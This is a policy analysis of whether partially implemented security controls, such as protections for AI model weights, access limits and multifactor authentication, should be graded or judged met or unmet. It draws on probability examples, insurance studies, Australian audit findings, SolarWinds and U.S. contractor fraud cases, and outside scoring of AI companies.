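An attacker who knows where the uncontrolled copies are will target one and succeed 20 percent of the time, the same as if the developer had never moved any copies. The table adds a third attacker, who tries every copy in turn. The calculation for this attacker treats each attempt as independent of the others.

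| Attacker's method | No copies controlled | 36 of 40 controlled | All 40 controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one copy at random | 20% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Finds the weakest copy and tries it | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Tries every copy | Nearly 100% | 71% | 33% |

With 90 percent coverage, the developer has removed 17.1 of the 19 percentage points that complete coverage would remove against the random attacker, which is exactly 90 percent of the benefit. A grade based on coverage would therefore be a fair measure of protection against this attacker, but it would be badly misleading for the attacker who finds the weakest copy.

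The bottom row also shows a limit of the practice itself. Even with every copy in controlled storage, a persistent attacker has a 33 percent chance of success because there are 40 copies to target. With only ten copies, all controlled, the chance would fall to just under 10 percent.

### How much the last few copies matter

Real attackers fall somewhere between picking at random and knowing exactly where to look. An intruder might come across a file path in a researcher's notes, for example, or might not. Suppose that the attacker has some chance of finding an uncontrolled copy and otherwise picks at random. While any copy remains uncontrolled, the developer gets this share of the full benefit:

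share of benefit = coverage × (1 − chance that the attacker finds a gap)

If coverage is 90 percent and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding a gap, the developer gets 45 percent of the benefit, and the theft succeeds about 11.5 percent of the time. At 100 percent coverage, no gap remains and the developer gets the whole benefit. Securing the last four copies therefore adds 10 percent of the benefit against an attacker who picks at random, 55 percent against one who finds a gap half the time, and all of it against one who always finds a gap.

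The number of exceptions is more useful to a reader than the percentage covered. If a developer has 4,000 copies of the weights and four are uncontrolled, its coverage is 99.9 percent, but an attacker who locates one of the four still has a 20 percent chance of stealing it.

The formula assumes that the attacker makes a single attempt and risks nothing by searching, that all uncontrolled copies are equally weak, and that all models are equally valuable. Some of these assumptions make partial coverage look worse than it is. If only four uncontrolled copies exist, an intruder may have to search longer and may set off an alarm while searching. An uncontrolled copy of an old model may also be worth little. But the formula ignores other ways of stealing weights, such as bribing an employee, so even complete coverage may reduce the total risk by less than the example suggests.

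### Cutting the number of people with access

Partial work can bring most of the benefit when the risk accumulates across many people and the attacker doesn't get to choose among them. Suppose that 500 people at the invented developer can copy the weights, and the target is 50. The developer has got the number down to 100. If each person has an independent 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among n people is:

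1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| People with access | Chance of at least one insider theft |
|---|---|
| 500 (at the start) | About 39% |
| 100 (now) | 9.5% |
| 50 (the target) | 4.9% |

The developer has removed 400 of the 450 people it needs to remove, or 89 percent, and gained about 87 percent of the benefit. The risk has fallen by three-quarters, but a binary test would mark the practice unmet both before and after the removals.

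This result assumes that each person poses the same independent risk. A foreign intelligence service trying to recruit someone will look for the employee who is easiest to bribe or blackmail. If that person is among the 100 who still have access, the cut may have done very little to stop that service, even though it greatly reduced the risk from employees who decide to steal on their own. The benefit would also be smaller if the developer mainly removed access from people who had never used it and posed little risk.

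### Telling the two kinds of practice apart

Partial implementation tends to give proportional protection when the remaining risk is spread over many people, machines or days and an attacker can't pick the weakest. It tends to fail when the attacker can find the weakest point and needs only that one. The same practice can do either, depending on what is missing, as these invented cases show.

| Practice | What is unfinished | Likely effect |
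|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Contractors are exempt | Fails if a contractor's password gives access to the weights |
| Security updates | Staff take ten days instead of seven | Helps by degrees: attackers have three extra days |
| Limit on data leaving the server | The limit is 2 percent of the weights a year instead of 1 percent | Helps by degrees: copying the whole model takes 50 years instead of 100 |
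| Limit on data leaving the server | A second network connection has no limit | Fails: the attacker uses the second connection |

An assessor could reasonably call all four "largely implemented". For the exempt contractors and the second connection, a verdict of "unmet" with a note of where the gap is would be more informative to someone deciding whether the weights are safe. For the updates and the data limit, the measured numbers (ten days and 2 percent) are more informative than a grade or a verdict.

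Counting can also mislead when the items differ in importance. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites research showing that attackers exploit only about 5 percent of known software flaws. A company that fixed only those flaws would be much better protected than one that fixed only the other 95 percent, despite having a far lower coverage score.

### What insurance data show about partial multifactor authentication

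The best-known attempt to test controls against real incidents is a 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, an American insurance broker and consultancy. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with records of insurance claims in the United States from November 2020 to November 2021. The records also included incidents that companies reported but that caused no insured loss.

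For each control, the analysts divided the share of companies without it that had an incident by the share of companies with it that did. They called this ratio the "signal strength". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. The results for multifactor authentication were surprisingly weak:

| Where the company requires multifactor authentication | Signal strength |
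|---|---|
| Remote logins | 1.25 |
| Administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical data or systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Marsh McLennan concluded that multifactor authentication has a strong effect "only when implemented fully". Companies that met all three requirements had about 31 percent fewer incidents than the comparison group (a ratio of 1.44). Supporters of met-or-unmet judgments could cite this finding as evidence that a partly implemented control gives little protection.

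The data don't establish that, however. The analysts compared everyone who answered yes to a question with everyone who answered no, regardless of their other answers, so a company that required multifactor authentication everywhere counted as a "yes" on all three questions. The ratio of 0.85 therefore doesn't describe companies that protected only their administrator accounts, although Marsh McLennan discusses it as if it did. To measure the value of partial deployment, the analysts needed to separate companies with none, some and all of the requirements.

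The ratios below 1 mean that companies that protected their administrator accounts had incidents more often than companies that didn't. An extra login step is unlikely to have caused that. More likely, the companies that adopt such rules differ from the others, perhaps because they are larger and attract more attacks. If such differences can push a ratio below 1, they could also account for some of the 1.44.

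The analysts also removed much of the information about partial implementation before they began. Most of the questions had only yes-or-no answers, and the analysts converted the rest to yes or no. On one question about managing devices, they counted coverage of 75 to 100 percent as "yes" and anything lower as "no", so a company at 70 percent went into the same group as a company at zero.

The study's largest ratio, 5.58, is for "hardening", which means automatically enforcing secure settings on computers and other systems. Because 96 percent of companies said they did this, the ratio depends on the few that didn't, and a few more or fewer incidents could change it a lot.

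Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells insurance and security advice and planned to use the results in a model of clients' losses. The companies answered the questionnaire themselves at a time when insurers might refuse cover to anyone who lacked certain controls, so some may have overstated their security. That would put badly protected companies in the "yes" group and make a control look less effective than it is.

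### Why better-protected organisations can have more incidents

The odd result for administrator accounts is not unusual. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on measuring cyber risk, shows how simple comparisons can make higher security spending, or even installing updates, appear to increase the rate of break-ins. A bank spends heavily on security because criminals want to rob it, and it may still suffer more attacks than a small shop that spends nothing.

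Woods and Böhme argue that researchers also need to account for the threat (how hard attackers are trying) and the exposure (how much there is to attack). In studies that did so, measures of security explained an important part of the differences in break-ins, especially when researchers used several measures together. But Woods and Böhme could not identify which controls work best, and described that answer as "unavailable based on current evidence".

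A company's exposure can matter far more than its security controls. Woods and Seymour describe research on web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. A comparison of half-finished and finished controls that ignores company size could easily measure the effect of size instead of the effect of finishing the controls.

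Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven by academics, and concluded that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. That supports recording more than a yes or no, but it doesn't quite support implementation grades, because their "how" includes the type of login code, server settings and the speed of updates, all of which an implementation grade can leave out.

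Woods and Seymour both hold positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer, and one of the 18 studies was Coalition's own. They acknowledge the danger of relying on industry research, which doesn't go through ordinary academic review. But they point out that routine work, such as updating software and closing unnecessary connections, had the best results, and nobody makes much money from selling it. This gives their ranking some credibility.

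Coalition found that its customers with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim. One gap therefore does seem to matter, but an increase of a third is much smaller than we would expect if it removed all protection. The comparison also doesn't account for the possibility that companies that leave one serious flaw unfixed are careless in other ways.

### Newer figures that keep the degrees

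The broker's next study is more useful here because its analysts looked at how widely companies had installed one control, endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches laptops and other computers for signs of an attack. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25 percent increase in deployment was associated with a further 10 percent fall in the likelihood of a breach. The analysts used questionnaires from thousands of organisations, and full deployment had the strongest results, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

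If each step removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, a company with 75 percent coverage is about 27 percent less likely to suffer a breach than a company with none, and a company with complete coverage is about 34 percent less likely. The company at 75 percent would then have nearly four-fifths of the benefit, as a supporter of graded scores would expect.

The earlier arithmetic suggests a reason. Criminals who send the same malicious email to thousands of people get into the laptop of whoever opens it. They are much like the attacker who picks a copy at random, so every extra protected laptop helps. The software may also catch an intruder who moves from an unprotected laptop to a protected one. Still, Marsh gives one average for all the steps, so the final step could bring a larger gain than the others.

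The study also illustrates how yes-or-no answers become less useful for telling strong companies from weak ones as a control becomes common. Between the 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82 to 91 percent, and multifactor authentication became nearly universal, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). But the type of multifactor authentication was still informative. Organisations using a type that resists phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details) were 9 percent less likely to suffer a breach than those using weaker types.

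None of these figures proves cause and effect. Marsh also found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident, even though rehearsals don't directly keep attackers out. Marsh suggests that the exercises encourage better habits and stronger controls elsewhere, but well-run organisations may also just take more precautions of every kind. Companies that install protective software on every laptop probably have other good habits too.

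### Strong protection for accounts, weaker results for companies

Multifactor authentication looks much more effective in studies of individual accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It found that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99 percent, as Woods and Seymour report, and that dedicated phone apps worked better than text messages. All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells one of those apps.

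The 99 percent figure for accounts and the 31 percent figure for whole companies could both be roughly right. An account either has the extra login step or doesn't, so the Microsoft study measured a fully implemented control. A company may have thousands of accounts, and an attacker who fails at a protected one can try others until they find an unprotected one. Woods and Seymour consider inconsistent deployment a possible explanation for the difference. This difference is the strongest real-world evidence that gaps in deployment can cancel out a good control, but it is indirect because neither study counted the unprotected accounts.

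Woods and Seymour offer other explanations. Marsh McLennan's clients may be large organisations that face more skilled attackers, and its simple comparison could have produced a false result. The attacker's strength clearly matters. In a study of Google accounts that they cite, login prompts on a user's device stopped 94 percent of phishing attacks but only 76 percent of attacks aimed at a particular person.

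### The British certification figures

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies organisations that meet requirements in five areas of basic technical security. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, reports that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Anne W, writing for NCSC in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, cites a later figure of 92 percent. That figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, which has an interest in the scheme's success.

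These numbers are much larger than Marsh's, but they may not be due entirely to meeting every requirement, because the organisations in the two groups probably differed in more than their certificates. By early 2024 only about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. DSIT acknowledges that organisations which choose certification may already be more inclined towards good security. In its survey, 76 percent of current and former certificate holders had taken precautions beyond the scheme's requirements, so some of the reduction in claims may come from those precautions.

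The free policy also covers only a narrow range of organisations and losses. Only organisations with an annual turnover below £20 million qualify, and the policy pays up to £25,000. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says on its page *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the policy doesn't cover money stolen electronically or cyber fraud. We can learn little from claims under such a policy about the theft of something as valuable as model weights.

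Even if the certificate caused the whole reduction, the comparison would not show how much protection partial implementation gives, because the uncertified group ranges from organisations with hardly any of the controls to those with nearly all of them. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in one of DSIT's case studies, found at its first self-assessment that it already met about 90 percent of the requirements. It would still have counted as uncertified until it met the rest. A useful test would compare uncertified companies that have most of the controls, as Marl did, with those that have few.

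DSIT also cites a 2015 study led by Such, in which the scheme's controls "mitigated" 99 percent of 200 software flaws. Woods and Seymour give a different account of what appears to be the same research, as published in 2019. The researchers tested the flaws against four hypothetical company networks, and only 137 of the 200 could affect any of them. The controls mitigated or "partially-mitigated" 98.5 percent of those 137. DSIT's summary leaves out that some of the successes were partial, which its readers would need to know.

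Woods and Seymour add that the researchers chose the flaws at random and assumed that companies would install updates on time. A real attacker would choose the flaws that offered the easiest way in. The 99 percent figure therefore has the same weakness as the 2.9 percent figure in the example of the 40 copies, since both apply only to an attacker who doesn't look for the gap.

### Why state attackers are largely missing

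Very little of this evidence concerns governments that might try to steal model weights. Cyber Essentials addresses common attacks that anyone can carry out with tools from the internet. Insurance records include only incidents that victims notice and report, usually after a ransom demand or a visible loss, so a state's quiet copying of a model might never appear in them.

Companies have been reluctant to share detailed records even of ordinary attacks because, as Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap*, information on defences, incidents and losses was until recently too sensitive to pool. The paper proposes cryptographic methods that let organisations calculate shared statistics without revealing their own data. These methods could improve the evidence on common controls, but the few companies that train the most advanced models would still have too few known thefts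 among them to compare.

For state attackers, RAND relied mainly on its experts' feasibility scores, which are rough averages of opinions. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND also looked for documented cases of each method working. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not how much a control that covers 90 percent of servers would reduce the attack's chance of success.

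There is some reason to think basic controls matter even against capable attackers. Before Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014, a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W., it judged that capable groups had carried them out using fairly ordinary techniques, and that at least one of five basic controls would have stopped each attack. The investigators were considering fully implemented controls, so their conclusion doesn't show whether partial implementation would help.

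By this arithmetic, partial coverage probably protects less against a state than the insurance figures imply. The strongest attackers RAND describes have the staff and time to search for an uncontrolled copy, so they are much more likely to find one than a criminal who sends mass emails. A developer could estimate the chance that such an attacker would find a copy by hiring skilled testers and giving them an ordinary employee's access for a few months. It would record whether they found any copies outside controlled storage and whether anyone noticed them looking.

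## Do grades blur accountability for unfinished controls?

Even an accurate grade can do harm if it lets a company leave a gap open. Critics of grading argue that words such as "partially" and "largely" make unfinished work sound acceptable, so nobody feels obliged to finish it. The Australian government is a useful test case because it moved its agencies from compliance answers to grades in 2018 and back in 2024. American fraud cases show what can happen when a company's public claims don't match its own records.

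### How a middle grade can hide a gap

Suppose an AI developer grades its multifactor authentication "partially implemented". The grade doesn't identify who or what still lacks it, which might be contractors, a few old servers or the machines that hold the weights. Unless someone identifies the gap, a manager can't assign anyone to fix it or set a due date. The developer can then record the same grade the next year without anyone having missed a deadline.

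A grade can also stay the same while a control gets worse. If the login rule covered 70 percent of staff last year and covers 40 percent this year, an assessor might grade it "partially implemented" both times. The developer could still tell its board that 95 percent of its practices are "at least partially implemented", and that figure would include practices it had barely started.

Supporters of grading reply that an "unmet" judgment doesn't include the missing item, an owner or a date either. They want assessors to record the gap alongside the grade, as C2M2's scribes can do in their notes. From a grade with the note "contractors in two offices still log in with only a password", a manager learns much more about what to fix than from "unmet" alone.

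They also expect that developers using a two-value scale will be tempted to mark nearly finished work as "met", which would leave the unfinished part out of the record.

Both sides are predicting how organisations behave. Critics of grading expect graded records to lack names and dates, while its supporters expect met-or-unmet records to contain more false claims.

### Australia's experiment with grades

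Since April 2013, Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) has required the national government's agencies to take four basic security measures: allow only approved programs to run, install security updates for applications, do the same for operating systems, and restrict administrator accounts. At first, agencies reported each year only whether they complied with the requirement as a whole.

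The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) warned in a 2017–18 report that this rating might not show how well an agency had implemented the measures. From the 2018–19 reporting year, agencies instead graded each measure "partial", "substantial", "full" or "excelled". A reporting website then suggested an overall cyber security level of "ad hoc", "developing", "managing" or "embedded". An agency could choose a different level if it explained why.

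"Managing" was the minimum acceptable level. An agency below it had to explain how it would improve and by when, so the rules already addressed the complaint about missing dates.

The definitions were less careful. "Partial" covered requirements that an agency had partly implemented, had not implemented at all, or didn't understand well. A reader therefore couldn't tell a half-finished control from an absent one, and showing that difference is one of the main reasons to use grades.

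ANAO nevertheless considered the four grades an improvement on the old compliance rating, noting that agencies had previously given one answer for the whole requirement and now reported on each measure separately. A met-or-unmet scheme could also separate the measures, so some of the improvement came from asking more specific questions.

### What the national auditor found

ANAO then checked the 2018–19 self-assessments of seven agencies. Three had claimed to have fully implemented at least one measure, and the auditors tested those claims.

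| Agency | Measures it graded "full" | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Four | Wrong about administrator accounts |
| Attorney-General's Department | Two | Wrong about updates for operating systems |
| Future Fund, which invests government money | Two | Right about both |

Two of the eight claims were therefore wrong. The Attorney-General's Department, which ran the PSPF at the time, had also reported its overall level as "managing", even though it had graded two of the four measures only "substantial". After the auditors noticed the error, the department acknowledged that the level should have been "developing".

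A later ANAO review of 18 agencies found that five had rated themselves "managing", but only one had appropriate evidence for that rating, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*.

All these doubtful claims were about "full" implementation or the minimum acceptable level, where a grade works much like "met". They are evidence that organisations overstate their own security, but they don't show that middle grades cause the overstatement.

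The auditors did find the problem that critics of middle grades predict. Six of the seven agencies had admitted to not fully implementing all four measures, and three of those six had set no date for reaching "managing". One of these, the Attorney-General's Department, described its strategy in its next self-assessment as "continual review, assessment, and improvement" and its timeframe as "on-going". It told ANAO that uncertain funding prevented it from setting a reliable date. The committee responsible for the department's compliance received no progress reports, so it couldn't tell whether the work was behind schedule.

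Other agencies used the same scale and kept better records. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, had rated itself "developing". It gave its audit committee a project schedule indicating that it was on track to meet its targets. The Future Fund had also set the end of the 2021–22 financial year as its deadline for fully implementing all four measures.

### How unfinished work became a success story

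In 2018–19, 72 percent of agencies reported that they had not fully implemented the PSPF's cyber security policy. ANAO noted in a later audit that the figure was also 72 percent in 2020–21, although these were not necessarily the same agencies.

The government's summaries sounded more positive. For 2020–21, the Attorney-General's Department announced that 98 percent of agencies had "substantially implemented" the PSPF's requirements, which also cover subjects such as buildings and staff vetting. Only 16 percent had reached "managing" overall. The department's *PSPF Assessment Report 2021–22* again gave 98 percent for substantial implementation, but the share at "managing" had fallen to 13 percent.

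The department published both figures each year, so it didn't conceal the shortfall. But anyone who remembered only the 98 percent figure would have missed that most agencies were below the minimum and that fewer met it than the year before. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that people can present a middle grade as success.

### The return to compliance reporting

The government ended the maturity ratings on 1 November 2024, according to *Reporting*, a page from the Department of Home Affairs, which now runs the PSPF. The department's announcement, *PSPF Release 2024 is live*, says the change was meant to obtain more accurate data and allow a more valuable analysis of weaknesses. It doesn't explain why compliance answers would be more accurate than grades.

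The department also announced a new assurance function to help agencies report accurately. If the reports become more accurate, it will be hard to tell whether the new answers or the extra help caused the improvement.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25* contains the first results. Overall, 92 percent of agencies reported "effective compliance", 8 percent reported "moderate compliance", and none reported "low compliance". The government had moved to compliance reporting, but its summary still had a middle band.

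That summary can also give too favourable an impression. By 2024–25, agencies had to reach a set standard on eight measures, known as the Essential Eight, up from the original four. Only 22 percent of government bodies met the standard on all eight that year, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. That figure comes from a separate report by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, and may not cover exactly the same bodies. The 92 percent also covers much more than cyber security. In the technology part of the assessment, 79 percent reported effective compliance.

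Reported compliance was even lower in a smaller group of 22 large agencies. Only one reported full compliance with all eight measures, down from five the year before, according to ANAO's *Interim Report Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26*. ANAO cautions that reported results can fall because the requirements change or because agencies change how they assess themselves. Some of the decline may therefore reflect more honest answers.

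Low compliance was also a problem before agencies began using grades. Under the original system, from 2014–15 to 2017–18, agencies reported more non-compliance with the cyber security requirement than with any other mandatory PSPF requirement. The standard has changed too much to compare the percentages directly, but many agencies left controls unfinished before, during and after the years of maturity ratings, so grades can't be the main cause.

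### SolarWinds' public claims and private scores

SolarWinds is an American company that makes network management software. Hackers hid malicious code in its software updates in an attack known as Sunburst, which became public in December 2020. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

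The SEC's case against SolarWinds included a security statement on the company's website. In it, SolarWinds claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, develop its software securely, and have adequate network monitoring, password rules and access controls, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). A customer would probably have taken each claim to mean that the practice was in place.

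The SEC alleged that SolarWinds's internal records were much less reassuring. The company rated itself on a scale of 0 to 5 in five areas of the NIST framework, and scored 0 or 1 in several areas over multiple years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024). The SEC also cited several internal reports and presentations about security deficiencies, according to the National Law Review.

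| Subject | Public security statement | Internal records, as the SEC described them |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The company follows it | Scores of 0 and 1 out of 5 in several areas |
| Access controls | Adequate | Poor marks in framework assessments and internal audits |
| Passwords | Adequate protection | Poor marks in the same assessments and audits |

In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but allowed the fraud claim about the security statement to proceed. The judge considered the company's other public statements too general to mislead investors, according to McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*. The judge wrote that, on the SEC's account, SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cybersecurity health". A judge must assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the judge did not find that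 SolarWinds had committed fraud.

According to a news release distributed by Publicnow (2024), the judge decided that the SEC had made an adequate case that SolarWinds' public picture of its security was "misleading if not outright false", partly because the company and Brown knew about the poor internal marks for passwords and access controls.

The case ended without a trial, and no court decided whether the security statement was false. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle. On 20 November, they instead asked for a dismissal that prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. They didn't explain what had changed, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency sought the dismissal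 "in the exercise of its discretion".

### Whether the scores hid the weaknesses

The scores showed SolarWinds' managers the weaknesses and gave the SEC some of its best evidence. Any concealment from customers was in the public statement, which contained no grades. Repeated scores of 0 and 1 also made it hard for the company to argue that nobody had known about the problems.

But those scores were very low, and the complaint about grades mostly concerns the middle of the scale. If SolarWinds had given itself a 3 for access controls every year, it could have argued that a 3 was consistent with an "adequate" system. The SEC would then have needed to prove what was missing and who knew about it. The case is good evidence for recording weaknesses honestly, but it doesn't show whether a grade such as "partially implemented" blurs accountability.

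The scores also don't seem to have made anyone fix the problems quickly, even where the grade was clearly bad. If the SEC's account is right, some areas stayed at 0 or 1 for years.

Some security executives drew a different lesson from the lawsuit, fearing that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and that their colleagues would stop writing down weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The risk is real, but met-or-unmet judgments carry it too, because a list of controls marked "unmet" would be at least as easy to quote in court as a set of grades. A company can keep its records honest and still reduce the risk by making public claims that match them.

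### Contractors that overstated what they had done

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money. Two recent settlements involved the Pentagon's 110-point scoring system.

The Justice Department announced in March 2025 that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had agreed to pay $4.6 million. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. Each unmet requirement takes one to five points off the score, so a 104 implied at most six failures. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, which meant that at least 51 of the 110 requirements were unmet. MORSECORP didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

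Georgia Tech's research corporation settled a similar case for $875,000 in September 2025. The Justice Department alleged that a laboratory working for the Pentagon had not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. It also alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The settlement didn't determine whether the allegations were true.

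These cases show that a strict scale doesn't prevent exaggeration, but not that it causes more exaggeration than grading does, because the Australian agencies also overstated their results. Nobody has compared the two rates properly. American cases become public only after a whistleblower or investigator finds a problem, and the ANAO audit tested eight claims.

The met-or-unmet scores did help to expose the exaggeration. Investigators could compare MORSECORP's reported total with the consultant's and see an enormous difference. A claim of "largely implemented" would have been harder to disprove.

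The law also treats an unfinished control differently from a false claim about one. A contractor that honestly reported −142 might have lost business, but it would not have made a false claim. This distinction gives contractors a reason to report "unmet" truthfully if they think someone might check.

### Self-assessment, secrecy and missing penalties

The Australian agencies graded themselves, and nobody was responsible for checking the results. The Attorney-General's Department told ANAO that it lacked the technical ability to check them and that a checking programme was a matter for the Australian Signals Directorate. The directorate said that verifying the self-assessments was not its responsibility. The department asked agencies for more information 78 times in 2018–19 and 45 times in 2019–20, but it reviewed only what they had written and did not test their controls.

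New South Wales had the same problem. Its agencies sent self-assessed maturity ratings to the state's cyber security office, which was supposed to begin auditing the agencies in 2020–21. The state's auditor-general later found that the office had not audited any of them, according to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*.

Met-or-unmet answers wouldn't solve this problem, because an agency can tick "met" as easily as "full". Australia's federal government now plans to pilot checks on the 2024–25 answers. IDM quotes the official explanation that the checks are meant to counter the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment".

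Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to press any particular agency. The government published only combined results because it feared that naming weak agencies would give attackers a "heat map" of vulnerabilities. When members of parliament asked individual agencies about their compliance in 2020, the Attorney-General's Department sent the agencies a suggested reply that used this argument.

The concern is reasonable, because the Australian Signals Directorate had seen attackers move between connected networks to reach the weakest one, and a public list of an AI developer's uncontrolled weight copies would help a thief. But combining results hides an agency's failures whether the results are grades or met-or-unmet judgments.

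Agencies that missed the standard also faced few consequences. ANAO found that the arrangements for ministers to hold agencies to account were too weak to drive improvement. It recommended that the government strengthen them, but the three bodies responsible for cyber security policy and operations only "noted" the recommendation. If no one penalizes an agency or demands an explanation, it can leave a control "unmet" as easily as "partial".

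The remaining objection to grades is mostly about how results sound in headlines. Officials can repeat a reassuring phrase like "substantially implemented", while "unmet" is much harder to present as good news. This advantage of strict verdicts is real but small, because a summary of the results can still use an equally reassuring phrase, such as "effective compliance".

### What a useful record contains

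Whether a control is scored "largely implemented" or "unmet", an assessor can preserve accountability by recording the exact gap, the person responsible for closing it, the deadline, and the outsider who will check the work. For example, the record might state that four copies of an AI developer's weights remain on researchers' servers, that the head of infrastructure must move them by 31 March, and that an outside assessor will search the network in April.

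The Tasmanian Government's *GOVSEC-4* requires something similar. A state agency that departs from a security requirement must explain the circumstances, describe the alternative arrangements, and outline the steps it plans to take. Requiring a description of the alternative arrangements is a valuable addition because it shows what protects the agency while the work is unfinished.

The person responsible needs to report to someone who can act on a delay. At the Attorney-General's Department, a committee was responsible but didn't receive the information. An AI company's security manager might have the opposite problem, knowing which researchers keep stray copies of the weights but lacking the authority to delete those copies.

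Organizations often set no deadline for fixing security risks. In New South Wales, 60 cyber security risks had no timeline for reducing them to an acceptable level, according to techpartner.news' *Third-party management of cyber ‘a significant challenge’, NSW Audit Office claims*. But a deadline achieves little if nobody enforces it. Some of the FDIC's repair plans, for example, were more than a decade overdue.

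For this reason, the record should also keep the date someone first found the gap. Otherwise a company could keep moving the deadline and make an old problem look new. ANAO keeps such dates for the weaknesses it finds in its financial audits. Most of these weaknesses concern computer systems. In its 2025–26 interim report, 73 of 86 open findings were unresolved from earlier years, and a few dated from 2020–21. Parliament can see from the dates how long each weakness has lasted, although recording them didn't get those weaknesses fixed.

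An outside auditor can also give a gap a more serious rating if it stays open. ANAO had criticised the Attorney-General's Department for not promptly checking whether people who had left still had access to its network. In 2025–26, ANAO found that the process still wasn't working and that some people had used the department's financial system after leaving. It raised the finding from minor to moderate.

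An AI developer could give the full list of gaps to an outside assessor in confidence. The assessor could then publish the number of open gaps, the age of the oldest and the number past their deadlines, without revealing where they are. Readers could see from year to year whether the developer was closing the gaps.

The developer also needs temporary protection while a gap is open. For instance, if contractors are still waiting for security keys, the developer could block their access to the weights until the keys arrive.

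## How outside graders have scored AI developers' weight protection

Outsiders who score an AI developer's weight security rarely get to inspect its systems, so they work mostly from what the company publishes. Two research teams have done this, one by judging each practice met or unmet and the other by grading companies from 0 to 100 percent. Both gave low scores, but they were scoring what companies disclosed and promised, which may differ from the protection in place.

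### Three yes-or-no questions about weights

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The third commitment was to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, three of which concern weight security, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator.

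| Indicator | What the company had to show | What did not count | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices for weights | Controls that specifically protect the weights | General good practice in cloud or computer security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider-threat detection | A programme that covers its own models or AI services | Similar services that it sells to customers | Anthropic |
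| Limited access | Only staff whose jobs require it can reach the weights | Limits on access to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

No company earned all three points through its own disclosures. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The other 11 scored zero. The average was 17 percent, the lowest of the eight commitments. Across all 30 indicators, the average was just over 50 percent.

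Wang and colleagues' detailed tables give a different average for weight security, 23 percent, because they give Palantir full marks. Palantir received these by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The paper's summary instead counts it among the 11 zeros. Neither score describes Palantir well, because a scale with only two values can't show that a practice doesn't apply. The Pentagon and the payment card industry avoid this problem with a separate finding of "not applicable".

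### Why the researchers chose a binary score

The White House did not specify how much a company had to do to fulfil a commitment, so Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into narrow yes-or-no questions. They expected narrow questions to reduce subjectivity, and thought scorers would find it simpler to choose between 0 and 1 than among several grades.

They concede that binary indicators are "potentially reductive" because a more complex scheme could capture information that a 0 or a 1 leaves out. They reply that anyone can combine many small indicators into a more detailed score. They also published the reasons and sources behind every score so that others could apply different criteria to the same evidence.

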